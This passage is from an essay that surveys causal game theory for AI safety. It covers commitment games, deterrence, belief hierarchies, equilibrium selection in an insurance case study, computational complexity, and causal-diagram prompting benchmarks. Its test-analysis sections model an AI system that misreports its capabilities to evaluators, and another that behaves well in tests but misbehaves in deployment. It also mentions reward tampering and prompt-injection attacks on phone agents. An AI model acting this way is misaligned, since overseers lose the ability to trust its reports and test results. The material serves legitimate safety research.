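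*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* disputes Bagwell's conclusion because that conclusion depends on excluding random play. When the noise is small, the games that Bagwell analysed always have a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one, and so does the game above. In that game's mixed equilibrium, the leader plays Bottom about 98% of the time. The follower chooses Right if it sees Bottom, and chooses Left and Right almost equally often if it sees Top. Because the leader rarely plays Top, a sighting of Top might well be an error, but the follower can't rule out that it is real. The leader gets about 2.99, almost the 3 it would get from a perfectly visible commitment to Bottom.

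Theory alone doesn't settle which equilibrium people would play. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's, each with a different signal quality. The experiment found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

Looking at the leader's action may also lower the follower's payoff. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, even a small reduction of this kind makes payoffs fall to what they would be if the leader's action were invisible. If the follower is sure of what it will see, it has no reason to look, and the leader then has no reason to keep to the commitment. Our example is an exception if the players can randomise. Suppose looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.01. In one equilibrium, the leader still gets 3 by playing Top 1% of the time, while the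 follower looks half the time and otherwise chooses Right without looking. The 1% chance of Top makes looking just worthwhile for the follower, and the risk of being seen makes the leader indifferent between Top and Bottom.

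## What can causal games contribute to AI safety, and what do they leave out?

Mishra and colleagues give designers of AI systems a way to specify a change and check whose incentives it could alter, but they demonstrate it only on textbook games. The closest those games come to an AI system is a firm's automated hiring software. They leave larger, empirical examples to future work.

Safety researchers had used causal diagrams before, mostly for a single agent. They used them to study *reward tampering*, where a system interferes with the process that calculates its reward instead of doing its task. They also used them to define deception and to identify from data which parts of a system are agents. Hammond and colleagues point out that existing graphical tests for incentives cover one agent making one decision, although many proposals for safe AI involve several agents.

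These tests are not straightforward to extend to games. Free information never hurts a lone decision-maker, but in a game it can hurt an agent if others know that the agent has it. A deterrence game from Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, illustrates this. A defender threatens to retaliate against an attack, and is either committed to doing so or bluffing. The table gives the defender's payoff first.

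| | Adversary attacks | Adversary holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Defender is committed | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
| Defender is bluffing | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the adversary can't tell whether the defender is bluffing, there is an equilibrium in which the defender bluffs and the adversary attacks, getting a payoff of 1. If the adversary can tell, and the defender knows this, then in the only equilibrium without empty threats the defender commits and the adversary holds back, getting −1. In principle, better monitoring could leave the overseer of an AI system worse off in the same way.

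### An AI system that misreads its test

A theory of who knows what applies naturally to safety testing, since a system may behave differently if it knows it is being tested. It may also know about the test but misunderstand its purpose, like the system in the earlier example from Foxabbott and colleagues, which mistakes an honesty test for a test of dangerous capabilities.

In that example, the system is highly capable with probability 1/10. It gets a payoff of 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for deploying nothing. The system, however, believes that the human sees only its report, and that the human gets 1 for deploying a system with low capabilities and −5 for deploying one with high capabilities.

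The system therefore always reports low capabilities. In its model of the game, the human would deploy it every time, for an average payoff of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. In the real game, the human deploys it only when the report is true, which is nine times in ten. The system gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average and the human gets 0.9, whereas honest reporting would give each of them 1.

To represent this, Foxabbott and colleagues use an *incomplete-information influence diagram*. It is a collection of models, one of which is marked as true. Each model contains a game and, for each agent, a probability distribution over the models in the collection. Because every model includes beliefs about models, even a small collection can express an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. The example needs only two models:

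- In the true model, the game is an honesty test. The human is certain of this model, and the system is certain of the other one.
- In the false model, the game is a capability test, and both agents are certain of it.

Most theories of incomplete information assume a *common prior*, meaning that agents start with the same beliefs, which diverge only because the agents learn different things. The example doesn't fit this assumption because the system is certain of the false model whichever model is true. A common prior would therefore have to give the real situation a probability of zero.

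Nash equilibria still exist in these diagrams under standard conditions, but they allow too much. The human gives no probability to the imagined capability test, so any behaviour in it counts as a best response, even deploying at random. The system has no reason to expect such behaviour from a human who, as it believes, shares its view of the test. *Recursive best response* avoids this problem by cutting off the chain of beliefs at a finite depth and working back up:

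1. Assume the system thinks that the human expects honest reports. The imagined human then deploys only after a report of low capabilities.
2. The system's best response is always to report low capabilities.
3. The real human anticipates this, sees the true capabilities, and deploys only if the report is true.

The answer depends on the assumption in the first step. Suppose the system thinks that the human expects every report to be false. The human it imagines would deploy it only after a report of *high* capabilities, so it always reports high capabilities. The real human then deploys it only one time in ten.

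A model that records only which changes each agent sees can represent part of this. It can represent a system's false belief about the game, as with Alice's non-existent reward. If we add a chance variable for whether the situation is a test, it can also represent the system's doubt. Suppose a system's payoff is 1 for behaving well, 3 for misbehaving in real use, and 0 for misbehaving in a test. It will misbehave if it thinks the probability of a test is below 2/3. If it puts that probability at 90% during tests and 30% in real use, it will pass the tests and misbehave afterwards.

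Such a model cannot directly specify what the system thinks its testers believe. In Algorithm 1, this depends on the order in which the agents choose. An incomplete-information diagram specifies it separately, so we can distinguish a system that thinks its testers trust it from one that thinks they expect it to cheat, even if both are equally sure that they are in a test. However, no single graph represents the whole hierarchy of beliefs, so we can use graphical tests within each model but not across the hierarchy.

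### Can testers infer what a system believes?

These models need the system's beliefs as an input, but testers may only be able to observe its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how far an agent's behaviour in one setting can predict its choices in another. It assumes that the agent chooses what it believes is best, and that it has learned the true effects of its decisions in the setting where people observed it.

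In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two fifths of patients have healthy blood pressure. Patients who both have healthy blood pressure and do well make up 1/5 of all patients under treatment A and 2/5 under treatment B. Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Which treatment will the system choose?

The data don't show how the drug would affect the other three fifths of patients. With the drug, B's success rate could be anywhere from 2/5 to 1, and A's from 1/5 to 4/5. So B's rate could be up to 0.8 higher than A's or up to 0.4 lower. The system's past behaviour would be the same whether it had learned a model of the world in which B is better or one in which A is better.

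Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can rule out a decision under a new condition only if some alternative's worst case is better than the decision's best case. The rarer the condition was in the data, the wider the range between worst and best cases, and if it never occurred, observers can't rule out any decision. So if a system can tell tests from real use, and people have observed it only in tests, they can't rule out anything it might do in real use from its behaviour alone. Testers would need further evidence, such as knowledge of the system's internal model of the world.

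### Supplying the model and choosing an equilibrium

Someone must also supply the right diagram, probabilities and payoffs. Vonk and colleagues report that practical applications of causal game theory remain limited, and that researchers often avoid causal and game-theoretic models because they are hard to understand and implement. They recommend identifying the stakeholders, their options and how these depend on each other before choosing a type of game and estimating payoffs. A small mistake can change the prediction. In the deterrence game, the prediction depends on a single arrow, which represents whether the adversary can see the defender's commitment.

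A defender of causal games can reply that a diagram at least makes such assumptions explicit, and that some conclusions need only the diagram, not the payoffs. But those conclusions are only as reliable as the diagram's arrows. If a designer overlooks a clue that lets a system recognise a test, the diagram will wrongly show that the system can't respond to being tested.

Trained AI models may also fail to best-respond. The framework's rationality relations can describe agents who choose in other ways, but someone would have to find a relation that fits the trained model. The graphical test for which mechanisms matter also assumes best responses. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that *settable systems*, a rival formalism that represents optimisation procedures explicitly, may be more suitable for analysing a machine-learning process.

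Their list of disadvantages also includes cases where a game tree works better. A tree shows more clearly that one choice ends the game while another leads to several more moves, as when an AI agent can either stop or continue a task. Trees are also more natural when the direction of influence between two variables depends on the circumstances, and theorists have developed more equilibrium concepts for trees. But a causal game is never larger than the equivalent tree and can be exponentially smaller.

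Even with the right model, several equilibria may give different answers. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a case study, based on the UK home insurance market, of a proposal to ban insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. In the model there are two insurers, and the first has 60% of the customers. A policy costs an insurer £206 to provide and is worth £296 to a customer. Switching costs £38 for the 72% of customers who are "savvy", and the rest never switch.

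Before the ban, both insurers charge £206 to new customers and £244 to existing ones, so savvy customers are indifferent between staying and switching. Depending on their choices, 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% of customers switch. The case study's prices after the ban are £288 for the first insurer and £250 for the second, with either 0% or 43.2% of customers switching. Weighting the outcomes equally gives the case study's conclusion that the ban reduces switching from 36% to 21.6%. With different weights, the ban could raise switching from 0% to 43.2%.

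There is a further problem, because the prices after the ban are not a Nash equilibrium of the model as described. The first insurer's savvy customers are again indifferent:

- If they switch, the first insurer can keep them by cutting its price by £1. Averaged over all customers in the market, its profit rises from £13.78 to £48.60.
- If they stay, the second insurer can raise its price to £295 without losing anyone. Its profit, averaged in the same way, rises from £17.60 to £35.60.

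However these customers split between staying and switching, at least one of the two incentives remains. The case study found that the ban would make customers about £29 worse off on average, and this figure therefore needs to be recalculated.

A designer can avoid choosing weights by requiring a goal to hold in every equilibrium, but must then either find and check all the equilibria or prove a result that covers them all.

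### Hard computations and forgetful agents

Mishra and colleagues say that Algorithm 1 is intractable in general, and practical only with few agents, few actions and a diagram of low *treewidth*, meaning that it is close to a tree. Fox gives more precise results:

| Question | Any diagram | Low treewidth |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent get more than a given payoff, if the others' policies are fixed? | NP^PP-complete | NP-complete |
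| Is a given set of policies a Nash equilibrium? | coNP^PP-complete | coNP-complete |

A problem is in NP if one can quickly check a proof that the answer is "yes", and in coNP if one can quickly check a proof that it is "no". A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class. The superscript PP means that even checking the proof involves a hard probability calculation. Low treewidth makes that calculation easy, but searching through the possible policies is still difficult.

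One can find an equilibrium efficiently by solving the game in parts if the decision rules don't depend on each other in a loop, agents observe only a few variables at each decision, and best responses are easy to find. The job market game doesn't meet the first condition, but it is small enough to solve by hand.

Another tractable case is a different kind of equilibrium, in which a trusted mediator recommends an action to each agent when its turn comes. This equilibrium can be computed efficiently if treewidth is low and agents remember enough. In a version of the job market where signals are free, the mediator also raises the worker's expected payoff from 0 to 3.5 and the firm's from 6 to 6.5.

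Algorithm 1 is guaranteed to finish only if agents don't forget. Fox shows why with an example in which Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins 1 from Bob if their choices match, and Bob wins 1 from Alice if they differ. Bob must submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted. If his two choices disagree, he loses.

Suppose there were an equilibrium. Alice can't be predictable in it, because Bob would choose the opposite side both times, and she would then want to change. So Alice must randomise, which she will do only if Bob is as likely to choose heads twice as tails twice. Let p be the probability that he chooses heads in advance and q the probability that he does so on the day. Since he has forgotten his first choice, the two are independent, so

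pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), which gives p + q = 1.

His choices then agree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. He loses whenever they disagree and breaks even on average when they agree, so his expected payoff is at most −1/2. But he could get at least 0 by always choosing whichever of heads or tails Alice chooses less often, so there is no equilibrium.

An equilibrium does exist if Bob can toss a coin once at the start and follow the result both times. This changes the game, because he must now know the result of the toss at both decisions. Fox notes that the same difficulty arises in teams that share a goal but can't communicate fully, so it could matter for groups of AI agents.

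### Diagrams as an aid to reasoning

One can also use a causal diagram without calculating an equilibrium. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have a language model draw a diagram of its task before acting. The diagram is similar to a causal game but has only one agent. It shows the agent's possible decisions and their consequences, such as a loss of privacy. A text version goes into the agent's prompt, and the agent can update the diagram as it works.

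They tested this on four models from 2024. One benchmark contained 4,050 cases of risky computer code, and gave these results for GPT-4o:

| Prompt | Refused | Harmful code succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17.8% | 69.9% |
| Safety instructions | 30.8% | 54.2% |
| Causal diagram | 46.9% | 41.8% |

On a benchmark of phone tasks, GPT-4o refused 80% of the risky tasks when it could update the diagram and 37.1% when it couldn't. Updating helped because many of the risks appeared only during the task. In ten further phone tasks, the agent came across malicious instructions, for example in a message. GPT-4o resisted seven of these attacks with the diagram and one with a safety prompt, while Qwen2.5-72B resisted three either way. Qwen and Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes added incorrect entries to their diagrams when attacked.

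The method uses roughly three times as much computation per action, and on a third benchmark it made agents worse at harmless tasks. The safety prompt for the phone tasks already told agents to identify risks before acting, so the improvement there doesn't come just from mentioning safety. However, the experiments don't separate the effect of the causal arrows from the effect of the extra computation. Today's agents are also far more capable than the models tested, so the benefit may now be different.

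Hahm and colleagues build their diagrams with PyCID, a software library Fox helped develop, and Foxabbott and colleagues draw on the 2023 work on causal games. Neither paper cites the UAI paper or uses its four primitive interventions.
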